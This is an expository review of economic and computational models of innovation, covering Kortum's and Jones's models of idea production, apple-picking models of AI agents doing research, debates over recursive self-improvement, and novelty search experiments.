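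Diamond also asks why China, which had more technology and more people than England in the year 1000, did not industrialise first, and why South Korea pulled so far ahead of the North after 1945. Koppl and colleagues attribute the time and place of take-off largely to chance, and assume favourable institutions as a first approximation. *Institutional diversity and innovative recombination*, a response to their book, argues that institutions affect both how much recombination happens and what kind. One could add this to TAP by letting α vary between countries. Bad institutions could then delay the explosion so long that it would be inevitable only in a weak sense. In one of the cases that Cortês and colleagues ran, cutting α from 0.01 to 0.0001 lengthened the wait for the explosion from 85 steps to 7,800.

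### Whether inventors leap past the adjacent possible

Diamond's main complaint is that TAP leaves out people who pursue things that are not yet adjacent. For example, the company Tolaram wanted to make noodles in Nigeria, where it could not count on a deep-water port, clean water or electricity, so it built a port, a water treatment plant and a power plant. Similarly, George Stephenson needed to run the Liverpool and Manchester Railway across a bog called Chat Moss. An engineer with 22 years' experience told Parliament that this was impossible, but Stephenson floated the line on a raft of woven branches.

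One can describe each of these as a series of adjacent steps. People already knew how to build ports and power plants, and once Tolaram had them, the noodle factory was one step away. Diamond nearly says so when he writes that such inventors often make their goals adjacent by supplying the missing components. Tria and colleagues give an example in which nobody could supply the missing components in time. Video sharing on the internet could not take hold when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits a second.

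Simultaneous discovery also suggests that the available options constrain even very capable people. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus separately, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes the fact that such cases recur as a sign that what is reachable at a given time leads different people to the same result.

The trouble with this defence is that it may work for any advance. A step in chemistry is one reaction, but nobody has fixed the size of a step in technology, so a critic can call Stephenson's railway a leap and a defender can divide it into many small steps. The dispute is testable only if a step can be defined without knowing the outcome. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing both leaps and small steps. In its model of record-breaking, each attempt is either a wholly new solution, with some fixed probability,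 or a refinement of the current best, and this one parameter is enough to reproduce three regularities in the data.

Diamond's point about foresight is stronger. The patent record suggests that inventors do not pick combinations at random, and Felin and Singell think that inventors use theories about what ought to work to choose them. In TAP, α_i depends only on the number of objects in the combination, so a sensible pair and a silly one have the same chance of success. Koppl and colleagues allow that the Wright brothers had enough foresight not to build an aeroplane from locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds, but their equation has no term for differences in how well people choose. Under TAP, two groups with identical components would progress at the same rate, even if one had a much better idea of which combinations to try.

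## The case that the easiest ideas are found first

Research employment in the United States rose sixfold over about four decades, yet productivity growth and patenting stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains this by modeling new ideas as random draws from a fixed distribution. In the model, new ideas are as good on average as they ever were, but as the best idea so far improves, fewer of them surpass it and the rest are useless.

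### Why records become rare

Kortum's rule that the Kth idea has a 1 in K chance of setting a record holds for ideas drawn from any continuous distribution, because each of the K ideas is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records after K ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 ideas and only 14.4 for a million.

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the model, derives a simple formula for the rate of breakthroughs on a product:

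breakthroughs per year = ideas per year ÷ all ideas so far.

If researchers have 100 ideas every year, each year's ideas are a shrinking share of all ideas so far, and breakthroughs become rarer. If the number of ideas per year grows by 5% annually, that share settles at about 0.05, which means one breakthrough every 20 years for each product. Exponentially growing research therefore produces a constant flow of breakthroughs, which is roughly what the patent data showed.

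How much each breakthrough is worth depends on the shape of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds q is q^(−θ), and a higher θ means a thinner tail, with fewer exceptionally good ideas. Suppose the current record is x. The chance that an idea which beats x does so by a factor of at least y is y^(−θ), whatever x is. Breakthroughs therefore bring the same percentage improvement on average, however advanced the technology. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Jones gives a short derivation of what follows for long-run progress:

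growth of the best quality = growth of the total number of ideas ÷ θ.

Doubling the best quality takes four times as many ideas in total when θ is 2, and 1,024 times as many when θ is 10.

Progress is even slower if the distribution of idea quality has a thinner tail. If the distribution is exponential, the quality of the best idea rises only with the logarithm of the number of ideas. Going from a thousand ideas to a million roughly doubles it, and doubling it again takes a trillion. So even if research grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate of that quality falls towards zero.

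In the general equation for idea production, Kortum's model with a Pareto tail has λ = 1 and β = θ, so r is 1/θ. Kortum also assumes that θ is greater than 1, which keeps the average quality of ideas finite. This makes r less than 1, so in the simplest version of the software feedback loop, progress would slow down even if AI systems did all the research. For r to be about 2.1, as in the earlier example with efficiency rising tenfold a year, θ would have to be just under 0.5. If AI research is that productive, either the quality of its ideas has a much thicker tail than Kortum allows, or past discoveries are improving the distribution that new ideas come from.

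Kortum left out the second possibility to keep the model simple, but suggests that a later version could let each success shift the distribution. One reason to make that change is that econometric estimates of 1/θ are generally below 0.1, and with values that low, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. Jones also reports that annual patent counts, which had been flat, have risen substantially.

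### An agent that can reach only some of the apples

In Kortum's model, all researchers draw ideas from the same distribution. But AI agents, which write code and run experiments on their own, seem to find some improvements faster and more cheaply than people do and miss others completely. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) is built around this difference.

Every possible improvement to an algorithm is an apple at some height between 0 and 1. Humans can pick apples at any height, but an agent can pick only those below its reach, h. Height measures difficulty for the agent, so a low apple may be one that people find hard. If the apples are spread evenly,

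share of apples left = h·e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−s_H·x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and s_H and s_A measure how fast each finds the apples within its reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

The best way to divide a budget is to spend each dollar where it finds the most apples. If agents are cheap enough, they should get the first dollars. Their returns fall as they clear the lower branches, and eventually a dollar spent on humans does just as well. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

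(1/s_A) × ln[h(s_A − s_H) ÷ ((1 − h)s_H)].

All further money should go to humans. The threshold doesn't depend on how much humans have already spent, because they thin out the high and low apples in the same proportion.

For example, suppose an agent can reach half the apples. Suppose also that spending is measured in millions of dollars, s_A is 1 and s_H is 0.1, so agents search ten times as fast for the same money. The threshold is then ln 9, or about $2.2 million. The table gives the percentage of apples picked.

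| Total spending | Humans only | Agents only | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| $2 million | 18% | 43% | 43% |
| $5 million | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| $10 million | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| $20 million | 86% | 50% | 91% |

Agents alone pick more apples than humans alone until spending on each reaches about $6.9 million. With the first $2.2 million, agents pick 44% of the apples, which would have cost $5.9 million with human researchers. With a second $2.2 million, they pick only another 5%, equivalent to about $0.9 million of human work, because the added agents search the same low branches as the first ones. Cunningham and Shetty therefore conclude that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are worth less than two humans.

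Earlier human work does not have this effect. If people have already spent $10 million on the algorithm, there are fewer ideas left at every level of difficulty, but $2.2 million of agent work still replaces $5.9 million of human work. A test of an agent's ability should therefore start from an algorithm that other agents have not worked on.

### One jump for each generation of models

Cunningham and Shetty contrast their apple-picking model with two common accounts of automated research. In one, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the other, AI systems can already do everything that human researchers do, and cheaper computing increases their number. Both accounts imply a lasting acceleration. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, after which the pace returns to what humans can manage.

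Continuing the example, suppose a company has spent its $10 million in the best way and 25% of the apples remain. A new model then raises h from 0.5 to 0.7. Spending $2.0 million on the new agents cuts the remainder to 15%, which would have cost $5.1 million with human researchers. After that, humans are cheaper again, and each million dollars spent on them finds about 10% of what is left. The company is permanently ahead of where it would have been without the new model, but its rate of progress is the same as before.

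Cunningham and Shetty quote a similar description of mathematics from Terence Tao. At the time, AI had helped to solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems, and about six hundred remained. Tao expected the next big advance in the models to solve a few more. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a much better-known one, the unit-distance problem, disproving a central conjecture in geometry. This fits the idea that reach grows from one generation to the next, but it also shows how quickly judgements about what is out of reach can become outdated. A review of ways to measure agents' ability by METR (2026), the research group where Cunningham and Shetty work, cites a study that attributes most of the gains between generations to greater reach and reliability. A study of simulated cyberattacks found that newer models had also become more efficient.

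In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) looked for the predicted pattern in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents typically made quick progress and then levelled off, and they matched humans only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. The Decoder notes in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* that the test did not include the newest models.

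One result of the same exercise fits poorly with a simple account of fishing out. The human labour needed for a 1% speedup cost around $2,500 throughout, even as training became roughly twice as fast, which implies a β near 0. The estimate rests on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about how long each change took, and METR doubts that the cost would stay this stable over a wider range. The contributors did say that ideas were getting harder to find, but their tools and intuitions were improving at the same time, so the effort per record had not changed.

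Constant human costs are compatible with apple-picking if training time represents the share of apples left, because each dollar of human effort then removes the same fraction of the remaining apples. Cunningham and Shetty also show how to convert apples into efficiency so that human progress slows in the usual way, with a positive β. The model therefore explains why agents would hit diminishing returns sooner than humans, but it does not determine how quickly research as a whole gets harder.

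Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where trying things is cheap. They expect agents to do less well at improving pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, because finding out whether a change works at scale is expensive.

Recent data make the second judgement less secure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If agents caused the acceleration, pretraining had more easy improvements left than Cunningham and Shetty thought. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: the results of two years of human research happened to coincide with a delayed increase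 in scale.

### When picking apples extends the agent's reach

So far, h has changed only when somebody releases a better model. In AI research the apples are themselves improvements to AI, so picking them could make the next agents taller. Cunningham and Shetty's second model treats each generation as one period. Agents pick every apple they can reach, humans pick some of the higher ones, and the next generation's reach is

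next h = k × (total apples picked − minimum).

The minimum is the number of improvements people had to make before they could build any useful agent, and k is how much each further improvement adds to reach.

Suppose reach has just risen by a small amount. The number of newly accessible apples is that amount times f(h), the density of apples at height h. Picking them raises the next generation's reach by k·f(h) times the original amount. Progress therefore sustains itself without further human work if

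k·f(h) > 1.

If k·f(h) is 1.2, a rise of 0.01 leads to a rise of 0.012 in the next generation and 0.0144 in the one after. If it is 0.8, the rises shrink each time and add up to 0.05. Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the time horizon lets agents improve the next generation by more than one doubling.

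The condition on f(h) assumes that humans haven't already picked the apples just above the agents' reach. In the model's equations, if humans have picked half of them, k·f(h) has to exceed 2, because reaching an empty branch adds nothing. Human success can therefore make it harder for agents to sustain their own progress, even though it also raises the agents' reach.

This resembles the requirement that r exceed 1 in the software feedback loop, except that the condition can hold at some heights and fail at others. Agents might improve themselves quickly through a dense region and then stall at a thin one. People could still help them past it, since the apples that humans pick higher up also count towards the next generation's reach. Progress that is slow today could also accelerate later if there were a dense region further up. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept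 and do not estimate f or k.

### If each discovery brings new ones within reach

The model's most important assumption is that the stock of possible discoveries is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in reality each human discovery lets agents discover more. For instance, if a researcher invents a new rule for adjusting a machine learning model's parameters, an agent can then tune the rule's settings and write faster code for it.

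Suppose we extend the model so that each high apple humans pick causes g new low apples to appear, and each new low apple agents pick causes m more. If agents clear them promptly and m is below 1, each human discovery leads to g/(1 − m) discoveries by agents. With g and m both at 0.5, that is one extra discovery. Agents would then double the pace of progress for as long as humans kept finding things, rather than cause a single jump. If m were 0.9 instead, each human discovery would lead to five more.

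If m reached 1, agents would never run out of work even if their reach stayed the same. The pace would then depend on how fast they could find and test improvements, which is Weitzman's processing limit.

A company would also keep spending on agents after the first $2.2 million, because human discoveries would keep replenishing the supply of easy ideas. Two agents could be worth as much as two humans if new easy ideas appeared faster than one agent could find them.

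Researchers could test this with fairly modest resources. After an agent has stopped improving an algorithm, people could work on the algorithm for a few months, and then researchers could run the same agent again. Under the original model, the agent would still find nothing worthwhile to do. If human discoveries bring others within reach, the agent would find new improvements, and their number would give a rough estimate of g.

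### Lambert's argument from the practice of training models

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also expects agents to run into diminishing returns. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) grants that AI is becoming central to AI development and predicts rapid progress in 2026, but expects the trend over several years to look closer to linear than exponential. Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, must keep running, produce bigger gains each time and lose little efficiency along the way. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three requirements.

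One source of friction is that agents are best at research with a single measurable target. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, agents tried to lower a small model's test loss. A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. The best researchers are also good at making many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. As a graduate student, Lambert saw great excitement about AutoML, the use of automatic search to choose a model's design and settings, but it never changed how he worked.

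Here a practitioner describes limited reach, though the examples do not show where the limit lies. AutoML's disappointing record is weak evidence about today's agents, because AutoML used much narrower search methods.

Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert compares the problem to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits the total speedup. If people have to do a fifth of the work themselves, one step at a time, no number of agents can make the whole job go more than five times as fast.

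This argument supports a low λ in the equation for idea production. It would apply even if good ideas were plentiful, but it would be much weaker if agents could set and coordinate their own tasks. Lambert expects the models to face the same difficulty, but gives less evidence for that than for the limits on human supervisors. Competition for computing power and disagreements inside companies also add some friction, which Lambert considers less important.

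Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Allen's evidence included a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because, in Kortum's model, patents can become rarer relative to research effort while productivity grows at a steady exponential rate, as long as research keeps expanding and the tail is thick enough.

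Some evidence now suggests faster progress than the linear forecast predicts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of a sustained acceleration or the kind of jump that apple-picking predicts. The two would look different only after agents had used up the improvements within their reach.

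*Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), written six months after the first essay, accepts that designing and running experiments may soon go ten times as fast. Lambert does not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. He thinks AI will mainly help companies sustain progress as the cost of scaling rises. He would reconsider if AI produced foundational breakthroughs that depended on imagination.

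## Models that contain both recombination and diminishing returns

Good ideas can become rarer while the number of possible ideas grows rapidly, and the pace of progress then depends on which happens faster. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. As in Kortum's model, the quality of each recipe is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far. But in Jones's model the number of draws grows combinatorially, so progress can continue even if exceptionally good recipes are very rare.

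### How good the best recipe is

Jones starts with a result that holds for any continuous distribution. Every recipe has a tail probability, which is the chance that a fresh draw would beat it. For a random recipe, this number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best recipe has the lowest. The chance that all K recipes have tail probabilities above m/K is

(1 − m/K)^K,

which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. So K times the tail probability of the best recipe settles down to a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. After a million draws, the best recipe is roughly a one-in-a-million find, and nine times out of ten its tail probability is between 0.05 and 3 in a million. The shape of the distribution matters only because it determines how good a one-in-a-million recipe is.

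Suppose the distribution is exponential, so that the chance of a quality above q is e^(−q). If Z is the quality of the best of K recipes, K·e^(−Z) stays near 1, so Z is about ln K. Since N ingredients give K = 2^N recipes, Z is about 0.69 × N. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes and Z is about 13.9. With 40 there are about a trillion and Z is about 27.7, so a million times as many recipes only doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, so does Z.

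Other distributions give very different results. The table shows the quality that one recipe in 2^N exceeds, using a standard version of each distribution, and the long-run growth Jones finds when the number of ingredients rises at a steady percentage rate.

| Distribution | 20 ingredients | 40 | 80 | 160 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 117 | 1,150 | 27,400 | 2.3 million | Keeps accelerating |
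| Exponential | 13.9 | 27.7 | 55.5 | 110.9 | Steady, as fast as the ingredients |
| Normal | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 14.6 | Steady, half as fast as the ingredients |
| Gompertz | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | Linear, so percentage growth fades |

The exponential belongs to the Weibull family, in which the chance of a quality above q is e^(−q^θ). The exponential has a θ of 1, and the tail of the normal distribution behaves as if θ were 2. A higher θ again means a thinner tail, and the growth rate of quality equals the growth rate of ingredients divided by θ.

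It is hard to say which row describes machine learning. A normal distribution arises when many independent influences add up, and a lognormal one when they multiply. Savings in compute often multiply. If one change halves the cost of training and another cuts it by a third, together they cut it to a third of the original, provided they don't interfere. That seems to favour the lognormal row, where growth explodes. But if savings always multiplied this way, researchers would not need to search among combinations, because they could include every ingredient that helped. Jones makes the opposite assumption, that two recipes sharing 39 of 40 ingredients are no more alike in quality than two that share none. He leaves the realistic case, which lies between these extremes, to later work.

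Researchers supply the ingredients. In Jones's model, the number they add each year is proportional to R^λ·N^s, where s is positive if earlier ingredients make new ones easier to find. With a Weibull tail, the best quality then obeys the general equation for idea production, with

β = θ(1 − s) and r = λ ÷ [θ(1 − s)].

A thinner tail raises β, and more help from earlier ingredients lowers it. The distribution never shifts, but some discoveries still have to come before others. Nobody could have made a smartphone before there were telephones and semiconductors, because these are among its ingredients.

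### The evidence from patents and publications

In Kortum's model, a constant flow of record-breaking ideas is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, steady growth requires more records each year, because the percentage improvement from each record shrinks as quality rises. With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, which is an improvement of 7% when the best quality is 13.9 but under 4% when it is 27.7. The number of records rises because researchers add more ingredients each year than the year before, and each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which produces about 0.69 new records.

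Kortum noted that US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model, this rise should have made the economy grow eight times as fast, but it did not. Legal changes since the 1980s may have inflated the count, but patenting also rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

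Breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, fit less well. They rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, but were fairly stable after 1950 and then jumped about eightfold by 2002. Growth in income per person was much steadier.

Kortum's model also implies that patents per researcher should fall as research expands. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks patenting by all US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research input rose. Jones's model allows this if earlier ingredients help enough. But the paper also finds a decline in the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for, so something other than the supply of patentable ideas may be slowing the economy.

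Jones points out another prediction that fits the facts badly. With thin tails, the percentage gap between the best and second-best recipes keeps shrinking. If firms owned the recipes, their productivity would converge and competition would wipe out their profit margins. Jones takes this as a sign that the model needs a separate theory of why firms differ.

### When every recipe costs a training run

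The model's most doubtful assumption when applied to machine learning is that researchers learn the quality of every recipe a new ingredient makes possible. The 41st ingredient adds about 1.1 trillion recipes, and a researcher would have to train a model with each to be sure of finding the best one.

Jones replies, much as others have replied to Akerlof, that researchers can discard bad recipes with almost no effort, and compares this to how a chess grandmaster sorts possible moves. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher has to study only a constant number of record-breaking ideas a year. Jones adds that research teams have been growing, perhaps because evaluating recipes takes more people than it used to.

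Suppose instead that every recipe requires one training run, and the total number of runs doubles every year. With an exponential tail, growth then slows as it does in Kortum's model, from 10% a year after a thousand runs to 5% a year after a million. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also concludes that Jones's steady growth slows if exploring combinations takes real resources.

The value of r depends heavily on whether evaluating a recipe takes a run. If we treat recipe quality as algorithmic efficiency and evaluation takes no runs, r is 1 when λ is 1 and s is 0. This is the border between a software feedback loop that speeds up and one that slows down. If every recipe takes a run to evaluate, r is only about 0.07 after a million runs, and even with a lognormal distribution it is about 0.2.

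Real research must lie between these cases, since people neither test every combination nor know in advance which ones work. To sustain Jones's result, their judgement has to keep improving as the number of ingredients grows. A laboratory that can test a million recipes has to pick out about one in a million when there are 40 ingredients, and about one in 10^18 when there are 80. Its judgement would have to become a trillion times more selective without discarding the best recipes.

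### AI as a predictor of good combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build this problem of selection into the equation for idea production. Let A stand for the number of existing ideas, as in Weitzman's model. A researcher can draw on only A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, so the accessible share falls from 10% to 1%. The number of combinations within the researcher's grasp is Z = 2^(A^φ), and the number of discoveries is proportional to

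(Z^ε − 1)/ε.

For large Z, a 1% increase in combinations leads to roughly ε% more discoveries, so ε measures how well researchers can pick out the useful combinations. When ε is 0, the formula becomes ln Z, which is 0.69 × A^φ. The table shows both cases with φ at 0.5. Its last two columns give discoveries per researcher, up to a constant.

| Existing ideas | Accessible ideas | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
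| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 10,230 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 693 | about 10^31 |

The last column shows that any fixed positive ε, however small, eventually makes the growth rate rise without bound, so Agrawal and colleagues don't keep ε constant. They assume that it falls towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the search space will in the end become too complex for any method of discovery. The model then approaches the usual equation, with β equal to 1 − φ.

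AI enters the model in two ways. A tool that predicts which existing knowledge a researcher needs, such as a search engine for scientific papers, raises φ. A tool that predicts which combinations will work, such as a program that ranks candidate drug molecules, raises ε. The search engine has the longer-lasting effect. If λ is 1 and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and r rises permanently from 2 to 2.5. The drug program speeds up discovery only until complexity outweighs its benefit, though researchers keep the extra discoveries.

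This ranking follows directly from the assumption that ε must fall while φ stays constant. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* makes this assumption partly because unbounded growth would break the model, which is mathematically convenient but gives little evidence about AI. The paper also defends the assumption by noting that 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. No AI could list them all, but a good predictor wouldn't need to, and the number of combinations doesn't tell us how hard the good ones are to recognise.

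The model also treats each AI advance as a one-time, external increase in ε. In AI research, the discoveries could improve the predictor and raise ε again. The model has no equation for this feedback, so it leaves open the crucial question of whether these improvements would outpace the growing complexity.

### Whether AI makes research more adventurous

In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be, unlike researchers in the models described so far. Combining distant fields is less likely to succeed, but success adds more to knowledge and creates more opportunities for others. The paper's example is econophysics, which applies methods from physics to financial markets. Returns diminish because more distant ideas are harder to combine and because of congestion among firms. A successful firm earns monopoly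 profits until another innovation displaces it.

In the model, AI performs a given share of research tasks. This makes every combination easier, and distant ones proportionally more so, which encourages firms to try more distant combinations. But AI also helps their rivals. A firm that opens up a new field attracts competitors who may soon displace it, so a more modest innovation can be safer. A firm chooses the distance at which the extra gain from reaching slightly further balances the added difficulty and risk of early displacement.

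AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps existing rivals innovate faster and, by making research cheaper, brings in new ones. It therefore makes research less adventurous if the two competitive effects together outweigh the easing of distant combinations. This can happen only if distant combinations create more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones do. Otherwise, faster displacement would reduce the reward for every project in the same proportion, and firms would have no reason to prefer modest projects.

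In the main simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms pursue increasingly distant innovations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then choose less distant ones. Knowledge growth keeps rising throughout because innovations arrive more often. In a second simulation, distant innovations open up more opportunities and competitors enter more readily. Firms start choosing less distant innovations at about 25% automation, and growth peaks at about 70%. Growth can fall even as innovations become more frequent, because each one adds less. For example, two innovations a year that each add 10% to knowledge produce more growth than five that each add 3%.

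Firms also tend to be too cautious from society's point of view, because they ignore the benefits of later discoveries by others. Holding automation and the number of firms fixed, Bazzichi and colleagues prove that slightly more distant combinations would raise welfare whenever an innovation adds less than about 172% to knowledge, which must be true of nearly every real innovation.

The percentages at which the simulations change direction depend on chosen parameters, so they are not forecasts. In the model, whoever innovates next displaces the current leader, and firms do not plan to build on their own success. AI companies can keep a new training method secret and pursue the follow-up ideas themselves, so the mechanism may be weaker for them.

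Evidence on the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. They also cite a study of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. After AlphaFold2 was released, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unavailable, compared with those whose structures were already known. Neither finding shows whether fear of displacement was the reason for the change.

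### Why growth data cannot identify the model

All these models can produce the same steady growth. A record of that growth is enough to calculate r, as Cunningham and colleagues do, but r is only the ratio λ/β. An r of 1.5 could mean that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, or 0.3 and 0.2. A sudden change in research input would help to distinguish these cases. If input doubled overnight, growth would immediately rise by 52% in the first case and by 23% in the second. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled many estimates of this kind. The reviews found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas but fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

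Even a perfect measurement of β would show only the net effect of recombination and fishing out, not the strength of each. In Jones's model β is θ(1 − s), so it is 0.5 if the tail is thin (θ = 2) and earlier ingredients help a great deal (s = 0.75), but also if the tail is thicker (θ = 0.5) and earlier ingredients don't help at all (s = 0).

The two cases would look identical while conditions stayed the same. But if λ is 1 and earlier ingredients stop helping, β jumps to 2 in the thin-tailed case and r falls from 2 to 0.5, so a software feedback loop that had been accelerating would start to slow down. In the other case, β and r don't change. A forecast based on measured β alone could therefore be badly wrong once AI changed how research works.

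### Observations that could separate the models

The size and number of individual improvements would help distinguish Kortum's model from Jones's. Under Kortum's model, the average percentage gain per record should stay constant, while under Jones's it should shrink as records become more frequent. Public contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun list each improvement and the time it saved, although people can make gains look smaller by submitting one large change in several parts.

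Researchers could also test combinations directly by listing the training methods known in, say, 2020 and in 2026, drawing a random sample of untried pairs from each list, and training small models with them. If the share of useful pairs had fallen more slowly than the number of pairs had risen, the supply of useful pairs would have grown. Results from small models might not hold for large ones, but the comparison would at least measure the supply of useful pairs separately from the effort spent looking for them.

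Another approach is to trace the ingredients of successful ideas, as Teng did for anti-allergic drugs. About 44% of the drugs recombined functional groups that included at least one pioneered by another firm and new to the drug's developer, while 35% recombined only groups the developer had used before. In Teng's model, rewarding new ingredients raises growth most in the short run but doesn't change its long-run rate, whereas rewarding recombination raises the long-run rate.

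This seems to conflict with Clancy's view that a field runs out of ideas unless people keep adding novel connections. Much of the conflict is over terms, since Teng would count a novel connection between two familiar components as recombination. In *Combinatorial Innovation and Research Strategies* (Clancy, 2015), researchers do best when they pursue the combinations that look most promising and also try uncertain ones to learn which components work well together. A field that pursued only the promising combinations could look productive for years while using up the ones it knew about.

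One can look for fishing out by counting what each discovery leads to. Clancy estimated how many further patent applications each US patent granted between 1926 and 2001 led to, and found that the number had trended downward since the 1940s. One could do the same for machine learning by counting the later improvements that depend on each new method. If newer methods led to fewer improvements than older ones had at the same age, despite more researchers looking, that would be a sign of fishing out, even if algorithmic efficiency were still rising at a steady rate.

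## The case for open-ended search and stepping stones

A new method can look like a failure when researchers first try it and still lead to many improvements. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think this is common on the way to ambitious discoveries. They use the term "stepping stone" for a result that makes a later discovery possible, and argue that it may look nothing like that discovery. People who keep only the results that seem to bring them closer to their goal will therefore discard some they need.

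Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective won't reach it in a reasonable time. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person has to push their fingers together first, which seems to make things worse. Lehman and Stanley add in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of progress towards it helps in choosing the next step.

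### Novelty search

Novelty search is an algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used it to evolve small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each network drives the robot for a fixed time, and the algorithm records where the robot stops. The networks whose robots stopped in the most unusual places then reproduce, with random changes that sometimes add connections. The score for a behaviour x is

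novelty of x = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over the k nearest neighbours.

Here μ_i is the ith most similar behaviour, taken from the current population and an archive of behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between stopping points. If k is 3 and the nearest robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores close to zero, even if the exit is just behind the wall. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to know when to end the search.

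Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the same evolutionary method using two other scores. One rewarded robots for stopping near the exit, and the other was random. The mazes had dead ends that led close to the exit, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the exit before it could get there. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
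|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, objective-based search succeeded every time but took about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than random selection.

The last row shows a limit of novelty search. Once robots could leave the maze, they had endless ways to stop somewhere new without learning to steer around walls. Novelty search also did much worse on the hard maze, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, when it compared robots only by their distance from the exit, because robots in opposite parts of the maze could then count as the same. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and comparing robots by where they stop already uses the knowledge that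 the task is to reach a place. The measure can be fairly crude, though. Novelty search still solved the maze when it was divided into just 16 squares, but took about three times as many evaluations.

### Picbreeder

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that replaces the novelty score with human taste. A user picks the most appealing images from a set, and the program breeds the next set from them. Users can publish their images, and anyone can start from a published image. Thirty people contributed to one image in this way.

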